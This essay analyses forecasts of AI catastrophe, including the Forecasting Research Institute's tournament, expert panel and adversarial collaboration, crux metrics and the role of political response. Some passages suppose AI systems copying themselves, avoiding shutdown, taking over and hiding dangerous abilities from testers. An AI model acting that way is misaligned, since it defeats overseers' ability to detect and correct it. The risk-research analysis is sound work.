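By the middle of 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared them with the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI, and superforecasters had underestimated it more. Three of the questions concerned scores on standard tests of AI systems: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). A fourth asked when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. These are the probabilities that participants had given to what actually happened, as reported in the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the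 largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*:

| | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups did much better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters didn't outperform simple rules that assumed either no change or a continuation of current trends. The institute also found no relationship between participants' accuracy and how worried they had been about long-run risks.

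The superforecasters' errors on AI questions count against one part of their 0.38% forecast. Someone who gave a 2.3% chance to an event that happened has reason to expect powerful systems sooner, and so to reconsider how dangerous AI might become this century. But the resolved AI questions were about progress, so the errors don't by themselves show that 0.38% is too low. A gold medal in mathematics is evidence of what a system can do, but not of whether governments will regulate the company that built it or whether the regulation will work. To test those beliefs, the organisers would have needed questions such as whether a particular legislature would pass an AI licensing law by 2025, and whether companies would then obey it.

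Faster AI progress could leave a superforecaster's overall probability of catastrophe unchanged. If she expects governments to act once AI looks dangerous, surprising progress may raise both her estimate of the risk if they don't act and her estimate of the chance that they will, and the two changes could offset each other.

The climate questions came a little closer to testing beliefs about politics. Both groups greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air by 2024. The superforecasters' median was 0.32 million tonnes a year and the experts' was 0.60 million, while the actual figure was 0.01 million. Few customers will pay for this service unless governments force or help them to, so both groups may have erred partly by expecting too much of public policy. If so, the experts were more optimistic about policy than the superforecasters, the opposite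 of what we would expect if politics explained the AI gap. However, the climate experts were different people from the AI experts, and the forecasters may simply have misjudged the engineering.

### Agreement about progress by 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has since surveyed a new set of experts and superforecasters about AI in regular waves. The experts include AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. In Wave 8, from April and May 2026, the institute repeated a question from the previous summer about how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap roughly halved.

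Their dates for artificial general intelligence had also become almost the same. In this wave, the term meant a system that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. In 2022, superforecasters had expected advanced AI 14 years later than experts had, though the definition and the forecasters were different.

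If slow timelines had been the main reason for the superforecasters' low probabilities of catastrophe, those probabilities should have risen by now. Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, asked about a disaster related to AI that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives the experts' medians under two assumptions about progress up to 2030. With slow progress, AI would be no more than a capable assistant to human workers, and the experts' median risk was 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. With rapid progress, AI would match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, and the medians were 5% and 10%. The summary's text doesn't give the superforecasters' medians, so it doesn't show whether their probabilities have risen.

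The panel's experts gave a surprisingly low figure of 10%, even though they were told to assume that AI would overtake the best humans by 2030. In 2022 the tournament's AI experts gave 12% for much the same event by 2100, without assuming anything about progress. The panel's experts may have had more confidence in society's response, or the institute may have chosen a less worried set of experts. The second possibility is a good reason to take the objections about expert selection seriously.

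None of the risk questions the institute describes from this wave told forecasters what response to assume. Those who imagined rapid progress had to decide for themselves whether governments would regulate, pause development or do nothing, and their written reasons show that these assumptions affected their forecasts. Optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress would leave less time for policy and society to adapt, but they disagreed about whether an AI disaster could ever kill a tenth of humanity, partly because some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first. The 10% is therefore still a headline probability in one respect, because it holds the speed of progress fixed but includes every response the forecaster expects. The slow scenario has the same problem, since progress might be slow because governments had restrained it. A reader of *Introducing LEAP*, the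 institute's announcement of the panel, suggested asking for forecasts conditional on specific interventions, as a separate panel on biosecurity has done.

Wave 9 also included a question about a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event before the end of 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters gave this a higher median probability (70%) than experts (62%) or the public (35%). Such an event could serve as a warning shot, alerting people to the danger without being a catastrophe for humanity. A superforecaster could consistently expect many such accidents and very few catastrophes because she expects people to learn from the accidents, or just because she thinks killing a tenth of humanity is extremely difficult.

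One of the panel's forecasts came close to an adoption probability. The panel forecast when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that this would happen by 2030. The experts gave 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034. Those who expected it early pointed out that Anthropic had already voluntarily held back its Mythos model, and that the EU would gain new powers under its AI Act in August 2026. Those who expected it late thought that companies' voluntary restraint would make government action unnecessary, or that governments would regulate how people use AI rather than its release.

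Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The order didn't count because the company had already released the models.

The median expert and the median superforecaster gave the same political forecast on this question. That is some evidence against the idea that superforecasters worry less because they expect governments to act and experts don't. But a single blocked release would be enough to resolve the question as yes, and the two groups may disagree about much larger responses. Two people could both say 50% when one expects a few weeks' delay to one product and the other expects a permanent licensing system.

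## How much of the gap is about policy

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 people how likely governments were to adopt particular policies and how dangerous AI would be if they did. Neither the 2022 tournament nor the later expert panel asked both questions. Half of the participants were very worried about AI and half were sceptics, as Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. On four of the five policy questions, the sceptics thought adoption was less likely than the worried participants did, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the sceptics were less worried because they trusted governments to act.

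The study was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree must describe each other's views fairly and try to agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. The journal *Risk Analysis* later published an article on it, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025).

### Two groups chosen to disagree

The sceptical group consisted of nine superforecasters and two domain experts. All 11 had taken part in the tournament and had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing human extinction by 2100. The 11 members of the concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject well, and the organisers expected them to give more than 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, suggested the first of them, and the organisers then searched more widely. Because the organisers picked people with opposing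 views, the gap between the groups doesn't measure how far apart experts and superforecasters are in general.

The organisers tried to fix what participants had disliked about the tournament. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and they had to summarise each other's views before looking for cruxes. The sceptics also read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy on why this century might be the most important in history, and most of them joined question-and-answer sessions with AI risk specialists. Over the eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

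The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This included extinction and any collapse that kept the world economy below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. As in the tournament, an AI takeover that left most people alive would not count.

The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the remaining gap. The two groups also disagreed under a looser definition of catastrophe. For AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the median was 32% in the concerned group and 1% among the sceptics.

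### Why the forecasts moved

Six of the 11 concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and none raised theirs. Three of the six gave political reasons. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because public opinion had shifted and most of the field's leading figures had signed a public warning, which made a slowdown or halt in research more likely. Another went from 25% to 20% because people were taking the risk even more seriously than the participant had expected. The third went from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about regulation and deciding that at least the European Union and the United States were somewhat likely to adopt rules that would meaningfully reduce the risk.

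The third participant also admitted to mostly leaving regulation out of the original model. The 21% was supposed to be an overall probability, but it was closer to a conditional risk, even though the participant was an expert who had spent weeks on the question. Others may have made the same mistake without noticing.

Of the other three, one had become more open to the idea that AI might take over without killing everyone, another had found that *Homo sapiens*' record of wiping out related species was less bleak than they had thought, and the last gave no reason.

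The six reductions add up to 55 percentage points, and the three political ones account for 38 of them. However, 30 of those 38 points come from one person, who said politics was only part of the reason. The group's median also fell because of one participant, who was in the middle of the group both before and after going from 25% to 20%, so the median fell by the same 5 points.

Politics also affected a few of the sceptics' forecasts. The sceptics' final median of 0.12% came from a participant who had started at 0.10%. This person had become less certain about how AI would develop and had come to think that people might find AI too useful to regulate. Another sceptic lowered their forecast from 3% to 2%, partly because AI developers were becoming more secretive and regulation looked increasingly likely, both of which might make the technology stagnate.

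The eight weeks began just after OpenAI released GPT-4, when governments and the public were only beginning to react to it. Eight weeks in a quieter year might have produced hardly any political updates. Still, these updates are good evidence that expectations about politics were part of the concerned group's forecasts and could move them by several points.

### The argument over society's response

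Rosenberg and colleagues sorted most of the participants' written disagreement into four areas: whether AI would become capable enough by 2100, how often AI systems would develop goals that gave them a reason to kill everyone, whether killing everyone would remain very hard, and whether society's response would be adequate.

The sceptics expected an adequate response because people would pay a great deal of attention to safety. One of them pointed out that professional testers, hackers and foreign governments all attack any critical software, which exposes its faults. Kim, a sceptic (the names are aliases), had become more confident since the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 that governments would regulate AI, because they were clearly paying attention. One of the study's moderators mentioned that regulators had slowed the progress of self-driving cars. James, another sceptic, compared humanity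 to an immune system that reacts to whatever harms it, and thought the concerned group undervalued very good but imperfect guardrails.

The concerned group replied that governments had handled earlier global dangers badly. Riley, a member, cited the near misses of the Cold War, the nuclear launch codes that were long set to a string of zeros, and the weak response to climate change. Riley conceded that efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons had some effect, but added that regulation usually comes years after the first problems.

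Riley also argued that a company could have a reason to go ahead with its AI even if the gamble is terrible for humanity as a whole. The company may see a small chance of catastrophe and a much larger chance of getting rich, and it would keep all of the profit but share the danger with everyone else. Every rival has the same incentive, and only a coordinated effort could remove it. Another concerned participant, Vincent, added that AI models would soon spread to less responsible developers.

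Both sides can cite history, but their disagreement about what is "adequate" is also technical, because it depends on how common dangerous goals are in AI systems. If such goals are rare, imperfect guardrails may be enough, because they would seldom have to stop anything. If nearly every advanced system would end up with such goals, the same guardrails would fail sooner or later. James and Riley could therefore make identical predictions about what governments and companies will do and still disagree about whether it will be adequate.

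A recorded call between Blake, a sceptic, and Wesley, a concerned participant, suggests that technical beliefs mattered more than political ones, at least for Blake. Blake insisted that the outcome depended on human decisions, including politics and regulation, and that the ultimate question was whether society would "commit suicide". When Wesley asked whether existing safeguards were good enough, Blake said they didn't seem to be, wasn't sure that anyone would invent better ones in time, and guessed that the effort would be "haphazard and partially effective". Wesley couldn't see how this fit with Blake's probability of about one in a thousand. Blake's reasons for the low figure were mostly that humans are hard to kill off, that the world is too complicated for such a specific disaster to be likely, and that 2100 is very soon.

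Teshi, another concerned participant, described the difference as one between "default-success" and "default-failure" reasoning. Many sceptics use default-success reasoning, in which they list the things that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, multiply their probabilities and get a small chance of extinction. Many concerned participants instead multiply the probabilities of the things that would have to go right for humanity to survive, and get a small chance of survival. A good political response is one of those things, so its absence makes survival look much less likely to them. To someone using default-success reasoning, its absence is only one of many failures that would have to coincide. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study noticed that the sceptics had summarised most of the concerned group's best arguments well but had left this one out.

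In a survey at the end of the study, no concerned participant named policy as the most important disagreement with the sceptics, but some sceptics named society's response. Blake, despite having doubts about safeguards, wrote that humans had a much stronger collective sense of self-preservation than the concerned group seemed to think.

### How to measure a crux

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 questions that took participants about ten minutes each and four that took about an hour. All but one were about events by 2030. For each question, participants gave their probability that the event would happen and their probability of existential catastrophe if it did. The researchers then used the law of total probability to calculate the probability of catastrophe if it didn't. When a participant's answers contradicted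 each other, the researchers asked for a revision or dropped the answers. They dropped 13 sets of answers, about 2%.

The researchers ranked the questions in two ways. The first, value of information, measures how much a person expects the answer to change their own forecast. Let U be the catastrophe and C the event in the question:

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U | not C), P(U))

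D(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far a new forecast p is from an old forecast q. A forecaster's logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. D is how much a forecaster who has moved from q to p expects that score to improve.

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary forecaster, Alice, who gives catastrophe a 20% chance. She also gives a 35% chance that, by 2030, AI will copy itself and avoid being shut down. Her estimate of the chance of catastrophe would rise to 28% if this happens and fall to 15.7% if it doesn't. With logarithms to base 10, the first change has a D of about 0.0080 and the second about 0.0027. Weighted by their probabilities, they give a value of information of 0.0045. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would have a value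 of 0.217, so this question provides about 2% of the maximum. Even so, it would have been one of the better questions for the concerned group.

A question has no value of information when neither answer would change the forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab* gives the example of Eve, a sceptic who put the risk of catastrophe at 3% whether or not deadly and expensive cyberattacks happened.

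A question's value of discrimination measures how much two people's disagreement would shrink, on average, once they knew the answer. Blake put the risk of catastrophe at 0.20% and Yael, a concerned participant, put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. One of the one-hour questions was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. If the answer was yes, Yael would go up to 30.5% and Blake would hardly move, widening the gap to about 30.3 points. If the answer was no, Yael would go down to 19.4%, narrowing it to 19.2 points.

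To average these two gaps, the researchers needed one probability for the event. Blake gave it 15% and Yael 31.5%. The researchers took the geometric mean of the two forecasters' odds, which gives a probability of 22.2%. The expected gap is then about 21.7 points, one point smaller than before. On the logarithmic scale the researchers used, the disagreement shrinks by 5.35%. This was one of the best questions in the study for bringing the groups together, but almost all of the disagreement would remain.

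The value of discrimination can also be negative, which means that the answer would probably drive two people further apart.

### Five questions about policy

Two of the five policy questions were based on a list of 12 ideas for US policy on AI that Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy published in April 2023. In the ten-minute version, labelled "Muehlhauser policies", participants forecast whether at least four of the ideas would be in the process of implementation by 2030. In the one-hour version, "AI regulation", they forecast whether the US federal government would formally implement at least five by the end of 2030.

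The other three were ten-minute questions. One was about enforced international agreements to stop or pause research on more capable AI for at least six months. Another was about an intergovernmental AI safety body that would include the United States and China, have a budget of at least $20 million and have leaders who understood existential risk. The last was about a US requirement to test AI systems before deployment.

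These are the medians for each group. The last column gives the median expected change in disagreement across all pairs of one concerned and one sceptical participant.

| Response by 2030 | Adoption probability, concerned | Adoption probability, sceptics | Concerned group's risk with / without | Sceptics' risk with / without | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI regulation (one hour) | 36% | 50% | 18% / 27.8% | 0.10% / 0.14% | 0.05% narrower |
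| Muehlhauser policies (ten minutes) | 65% | 15% | 20% / 22.9% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 7.1% wider |
| Intergovernmental body | 25% | 15% | 17% / 22.2% | 0.10% / 0.12% | 0.9% wider |
| Six-month pause | 5% | 3% | 9% / 21.8% | 0.09% / 0.10% | 1.5% wider |
| Required testing | 80% | 10% | 21% / 21% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 0.03% wider |

The groups' biggest political disagreement was about required testing, which the concerned group thought very likely and the sceptics very unlikely. This contributes almost nothing to their disagreement about catastrophe, because each group's median risk estimate was the same with testing as without it. By contrast, the six-month pause would more than halve the concerned group's risk estimate, but both groups thought it would almost certainly not happen.

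This is why the policy questions had little value of information. For the median concerned participant, the question about the intergovernmental body had 0.71% of the maximum possible value, AI regulation 0.44%, the Muehlhauser policies 0.40%, the pause 0.27% and required testing zero. A question about whether three of five named alignment researchers would halve their own probabilities of catastrophe had 2.43%. For the median sceptic, none of the policy questions had more than 0.03%.

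Learning the answers to four of these questions would tend to widen the disagreement, as the Muehlhauser policies illustrate. The concerned group gives the policies a 65% chance of adoption and the sceptics give them 15%, which combine to about 36%. The concerned group's risk averages 21% at its own adoption probability but 21.8% at the combined one, which gives more weight to futures without the policies. The sceptics' risk stays at 0.10%, so the expected gap grows. The METR question narrowed the gap between Blake and Yael for the same reason. The sceptic again thought the event less likely, but this event was bad news, so the combined probability gave more weight to futures that would reassure the worried participant.

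A large fall in investment affected the sceptics' forecasts more than any of these policies. If annual global corporate investment in AI fell to a quarter of its 2021 level or below by 2030, the sceptics' median estimate of the risk would halve to 0.05%, and the concerned group's would fall to 10%. The sceptics would therefore lower their forecasts if AI development slowed a great deal, but they didn't expect these policies to come with such a slowdown.

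### Swapping beliefs about regulation

AI regulation is the best policy question for finding out how much of the gap is political, since participants spent about an hour on it and it is the only one on which the sceptics were more optimistic about adoption. The medians give these headline probabilities:

Concerned group: 0.36 × 18% + 0.64 × 27.77% = 24.3%

Sceptical group: 0.50 × 0.10% + 0.50 × 0.14% = 0.12%

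The gap is about 24 points. If the concerned group keeps its own conditional risks but takes over the sceptics' adoption probability, the result is:

0.50 × 18% + 0.50 × 27.77% = 22.9%

Different expectations about whether the United States would adopt these policies therefore explain roughly 1.4 of the 24 points, or about 6%. The share is smaller if the swaps are made in the other order, because replacing the concerned group's conditional risks with the sceptics' lowers its headline probability to 0.13%, and then replacing its adoption probability lowers it by less than another hundredth of a point. Averaged over the two orders, these expectations explain 0.7 points.

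Even if both groups agreed that the regulation was coming, the concerned group's forecast would be 18% and the sceptics' would be 0.10%. So most of the disagreement in this calculation is about how dangerous AI would be with these policies and without them.

In the ten-minute version of the question, by contrast, using the sceptics' political expectations would slightly raise the concerned group's risk forecast for three of the policies and leave it unchanged for the fourth. With the sceptics' 15% for the Muehlhauser policies, the forecast would rise by 1.4 points, from 21% to 22.4%. It would rise by about half a point for the intergovernmental body and 0.3 points for the pause, and would not change for required testing.

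The two versions of the regulation question are hard to reconcile. The sceptics gave a 15% chance to four policies and a 50% chance to five, though five should be harder to get than four. The concerned group's forecast fell from 65% to 36%. The wording differed slightly, not everyone answered every ten-minute question, and political news may have come out in between. People probably also thought more carefully when they had an hour. Because a forecast could move by 35 points between versions, the answers don't firmly establish which group was more optimistic about politics. The conclusion that adoption explains little of the gap is safer, because neither version moves the concerned group's risk estimate by more than 1.5 points.

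The calculation also combines medians, which isn't strictly valid because the median adoption probability and the median conditional risks may come from different people. That is why the concerned group's figures add up to 24.3% when its median forecast at the start was 25%. A proper calculation would do the swap for each pair of participants and then summarise the results.

With only 11 people in each group, one unusual participant can also make a large difference. To see how much the results depended on chance, Rosenberg and colleagues drew many random samples from each group, with some people appearing more than once and others not at all. For the sceptics, the AI regulation question scored higher than the one ranked just below it in only about half of the samples, and they concluded that luck had probably made it look more informative than it was.

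Nobody knows whether people are good at conditional forecasts like these. On one question, the concerned group's median estimate of the risk if deadly AI accidents happened was 37% after ten minutes' thought and 17% after an hour. Forecasts of the risk in futures where a policy exists may also not measure how much the policy itself would change that risk.

Participants' behaviour is another reason for caution. Rosenberg and colleagues noticed that concerned participants often said particular policies would hardly change their forecasts, yet a few had changed them substantially when policymakers merely started paying attention. One explanation is that people are bad at predicting their own reactions. Another is that the attention was evidence of a much broader response than any single policy. Someone who sees governments start to pay attention might expect five of Muehlhauser's ideas, plus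 treaties, better safety work and more careful companies, perhaps decades later. If the second explanation is right, the swap for regulation captures only a small part of what the concerned group meant by politics.

### Responses after 2030

The policy questions only cover the years to 2030, but the catastrophe forecasts run to 2100. A sceptic who forecasts the risk if there is no regulation by 2030 can still assume that governments will regulate in 2035, or as soon as AI looks dangerous. The sceptics' 0.14% may therefore reflect a good deal of optimism about policy, which the swap counts as a belief about the danger.

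As with the tournament's medians, politics could in principle explain the whole gap. A sceptic who put the risk at 27.77% without an adequate response and at zero with one would arrive at 0.14% if they were 99.5% sure that the response would come after 2030. Some people may be that confident in governments, but Blake wasn't, and the sceptics' other arguments were largely about AI systems' goals, the difficulty of killing everyone and the slow pace of technological change.

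A survey of longer-term outcomes provides some evidence about how each group expected society to respond to powerful AI, defined as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas. The median sceptic gave a 20.4% chance that, by 2100, humanity would develop powerful AI but not deploy it widely, whether because of coordinated human decisions, high costs or some other reason. The median concerned participant gave this a 4% chance.

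We can do a rough swap with that difference too. The concerned group gave a 12% chance that nobody would develop powerful AI by 2100. Together with their 4%, this leaves 84% for all other futures. Replacing the 4% with the sceptics' 20.4% leaves 67.6%. If all the risk lies in those other futures and shrinks in proportion, the concerned group's initial 25% falls to about 20%. This closes five points of the gap, far more than regulation by 2030 did. Some of the five points are due to economics, since high costs could also keep AI off the market. But the calculation leaves out any response that makes widely deployed AI safer, so the total political share could still be larger.

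Other survey answers count against the idea that the sceptics trust society to handle AI well. Their median forecast was a 4% chance that, by 2100, people would deliberately use AI to make life miserable, for example by building a worldwide surveillance state. The concerned group's median was 2%. The sceptics also gave a 30% chance that AI would lead to at least one of several very bad outcomes within the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of more than half the population and very low human well-being. This was not far below the concerned group's 40%.

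The groups differed much more about when such things might happen. The concerned group gave a 35% chance of one of the bad outcomes happening before 2100, and the sceptics gave 7.6%. For the period from 2200 to 3023, the concerned group gave 1% and the sceptics 20%. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The sceptics seem to have had more doubt that AI could end very badly this century than that it could ever do so.

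Part of that expected delay may be political. When the researchers asked why AI would take so long to displace humans, sceptics mentioned the difficulty of physical work, a shortage of useful training data and the many tasks that would still need people. They also said society might decide not to deploy the technology widely. The researchers didn't ask them how much sooner they would expect AI to displace humans if society never made that decision.

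## How danger, forecasts and political response affect one another

The calculations so far changed either a forecaster's view of the politics or their view of the danger, and held the other fixed. In practice the two are connected. A disaster, or a forecast of one, can frighten governments into acting, and a sensible forecaster allows for both. People may also refuse to believe in a danger because they dislike a proposed response to it, but that is a mistake.

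### When danger prompts a response

The adversarial collaboration of 2023 included a question about "escalating warning shots", meaning two AI disasters by 2030, the second larger than the first. The first had to kill at least 10,000 people or do at least $1 billion of damage within three days. The second had to follow within three years and kill at least 100,000 people or do at least $10 billion of damage. Two accidents that killed nobody would count if they did enough damage.

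The organisers asked this question twice, once for a ten-minute answer and once for an answer that took about an hour. Rosenberg and colleagues give these medians, along with the number of people who would become more or less worried if the disasters happened:

| | People who answered | Chance of the disasters | Risk if they happen | Risk if they don't | More / less worried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
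| Concerned, ten minutes | 8 | 9% | 37% | 23.3% | 6 / 2 |
| Concerned, one hour | 7 | 5% | 17% | 23.4% | 3 / 4 |
| Sceptics, ten minutes | 8 | 0.20% | 0.32% | 0.10% | 6 / 1 |
| Sceptics, one hour | 11 | 0.25% | 1.30% | 0.10% | 8 / 2 |

The disasters were some of the worst news the concerned group could receive in the ten-minute version, but mildly good news in the one-hour version.

The wording probably doesn't explain the change. Both versions used the same text, except that the organisers added two clarifications to the longer one. The first required the harm to come from AI acting autonomously or from something that recent advances in AI had made possible. Drone attacks in Ukraine wouldn't count, but a terrorist attack with a much deadlier bioweapon built using AI would. The second defined damage as economic damage, not a fall in share prices. These clarifications mostly rule out minor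 cases, so if anything they should have made the disasters more alarming.

The small samples are a bigger problem. Eight concerned participants answered the short version and seven answered the long one. Those seven split four to three on whether the disasters would make them less worried, so one person changing sides would have reversed the majority. One participant put the risk after two such disasters at 90%, and another put it at 6%. The 17% is therefore poor evidence that warning shots would make the world safer. The split does show that people who are all very worried about AI can disagree about whether a disaster would be good or bad news.

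Forecasters can disagree about whether a warning shot should raise or lower the probability of catastrophe. It is evidence that AI systems are dangerous and hard to control, which should raise the forecast, but it may also push governments to act, which should lower it. Imagine a forecaster who thinks there is a 30% chance of a strong political response, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 5% with that response and 35% without it. Her overall probability of catastrophe is 26%. After two AI disasters, she raises the two risks to 10% and 60%. If she still gives a strong response a 30% chance, her overall probability rises to 45%. It falls below 26% only if she now gives the response more than a 68% chance.

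People may also see at once that a disaster is bad but take longer to think through what legislatures would do afterwards. One concerned participant had mostly left regulation out of their initial forecast of catastrophe, so others could easily have left it out of a ten-minute answer. If so, we should be wary of the answers to a simpler question, asked only in the short form, about a single AI disaster by 2030 that killed more than 10,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage. The concerned group's median estimate of the risk was 32% if this happened and 22% if it didn't, and seven of the eight who answered would become more worried.

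The sceptics' forecasts moved in the opposite direction from the concerned group's. Their median risk estimate was about three times as high after two disasters as without them in the short version, and 13 times as high in the long one. Rosenberg and colleagues explain that the sceptics expected AI to do little serious harm by 2030 and expected society to respond well to any early signs of it. Two escalating disasters would prove both expectations wrong.

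The second disaster matters most. James, the sceptic who compared humanity to an immune system, wrote that for him to raise his forecast, "it's not sufficient that an AI does something bad", because people would do something about it. Blake thought a limited warning shot could reduce the risk if it raised enough alarm, but would worry more if the harm continued or grew. A second disaster ten times as large, within three years of the first, would suggest that humanity's response had failed.

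### Danger without a disaster

Governments might also react if a test reveals a dangerous ability before it does any harm. The METR question was about one such discovery, that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. If testers found this, eight of the 11 concerned participants would become more worried and three would become less worried. Riley thought such a finding would make an adequate policy response more likely but would also mean that dangerous AI was closer, and didn't know "how it all washes out". Zoe would be a little less worried, because the finding would show that the tests were working.

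Ume's forecast would drop from 60% to 3%, for a reason unrelated to politics. Ume thought that a misaligned system clever enough to have these abilities would be foolish to display them, so any system that displayed them would probably be aligned.

Ume's argument is a problem for anyone who relies on warning shots. They help only if dangerous systems reveal themselves while people can still stop them. Whether this happens makes a great difference to the headline probability, as a simple example shows. Suppose AI is equally likely to be very dangerous or fairly safe:

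| | Chance of a response | Risk with it | Risk without it | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very dangerous, with early accidents | 90% | 5% | 80% | 12.5% |
| Fairly safe, with no accidents | 10% | 1% | 5% | 4.6% |

The headline probability is the average of the last column, about 8.6%. If accidents give no warning, the response has a 50% chance in both cases. The average chance of a response is the same as before, but the headline probability rises to about 22.8%, because governments are no longer more likely to act when the danger is greater. Two forecasters could therefore agree about how dangerous AI might be and how often governments will act, yet give headline probabilities that differ by a factor of more than two and a half, because only one of them expects accidents to give warning in time.

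In its Conditional Trees study, the Forecasting Research Institute used chains of conditional forecasts from AI experts to look for events that would help predict the eventual risk. It asked about another kind of warning shot, "administrative disempowerment", in which people lose administrative control to AI, whether or not there are deaths or damage. The experts thought a catastrophe was more likely if this happened.

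When a reader asked why a warning shot would raise the risk, the researchers suggested that this type might not provoke a reaction that makes people safer, or might be especially hard to recover from. They also warned that only four to six experts had answered each question, and that the few randomly assigned to this one might have had little faith in society's response. They pointed out that the concerned group in the adversarial collaboration, which had many of the same members, had become less worried when the warning shots involved deaths and damage. But that is true only of the group's one-hour answers. Its ten-minute answers moved in the same direction as the experts' answers in the Conditional Trees study.

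The researchers' first explanation is still plausible. Voters and legislators understand mass deaths immediately, whereas a gradual loss of control over an administration might look like a technical or legal dispute. If so, the warning shots most likely to produce a response are those that resemble familiar disasters, which may not be the best evidence about the risk of an AI takeover.

### When a forecast prompts a response

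James also described what Rosenberg and colleagues call the warning paradox. He said his forecast was low partly because AI safety researchers' forecasts were high, and he expected people who were so worried to work hard on the problem. He added that their forecasts might be high partly because people like him were so relaxed. He found it interesting, "and perhaps unwise", that he was more confident than the researchers were that they would make progress.

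James's reasoning risks counting the same safety work twice. A safety researcher's headline probability already accounts for the progress she expects to make, so her worry is a reason to forecast a lower probability only if she has underestimated what she and her colleagues will achieve, or how many other people their warnings will persuade. Other sceptics treated other people's worry as a reason to raise their forecasts. One doubled their forecast because most people's were higher, and another raised theirs partly because they had learned how worried some of AI's pioneers were.

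Still, warnings change behaviour, so publishing a forecast may change the outcome it predicts. In 1954 the social scientist Herbert Simon asked whether a pollster could publish an election forecast that would still be right after voters had read it. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani published a similar analysis of social and economic predictions the same year. Both papers concluded that a correct public forecast exists if people's reactions change continuously with the number published.

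Suppose the forecast is a single probability, x, and let g(x) be the true risk after someone publishes it. When x is 0%, g(x) can't be lower than x, and when x is 100%, g(x) can't be higher than x. So if g has no jumps, there must be at least one value of x from 0% to 100%, called a fixed point, where g(x) = x. A forecaster who publishes a fixed point will be right.

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 60% without a response and 5% with one, and that the chance of adoption is twice the published forecast, up to a maximum of 100%. For any published forecast x up to 50%, the true risk is then:

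g(x) = 2x × 5% + (1 − 2x) × 60% = 60% − 1.1x

A forecaster who thinks nobody will respond publishes 60%. This makes a response certain, and the true risk falls to 5%. A colleague who sees how well governments have reacted then publishes 5%, which lowers the chance of a response to 10% and raises the true risk to 54.5%. Each forecast would have been reasonable if nobody had read it, but publishing it made it wrong. The only forecast that matches the risk resulting from its publication is about 28.6%, which gives the response a 57.1% chance.

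If the political response changes abruptly at some forecast level, there may be no correct forecast. Suppose the true risk is 60% if governments do nothing and 5% if they act, and they act only when the published risk is at least 30%. Any forecast below 30% is then too low, and any forecast of 30% or above is too high, so even a forecaster who understood AI and politics perfectly could not publish a correct one.

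A fixed point can also be hard to reach. Suppose the forecaster in the first example publishes a new forecast every year, setting it to the true risk that the previous year's forecast produced. Her forecasts start at 60%, fall to 5%, rise to 54.5%, and then keep alternating between 5% and 54.5%. Her corrections overshoot because each extra point in the published forecast lowers the true risk by 1.1 points. If adoption were only 1.5 times the published forecast, each extra point would lower the risk by 0.825 points, and her forecasts would gradually settle at about 32.9%.

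Juan Perdomo and colleagues studied this process in machine learning in a 2020 paper, *Performative Prediction*. For example, a bank that predicts a borrower will default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The researchers call a model performatively stable if it remains the best model for the data that its own use produces, and they prove that repeated retraining leads to such a model when the world's reaction to the model is weak enough.

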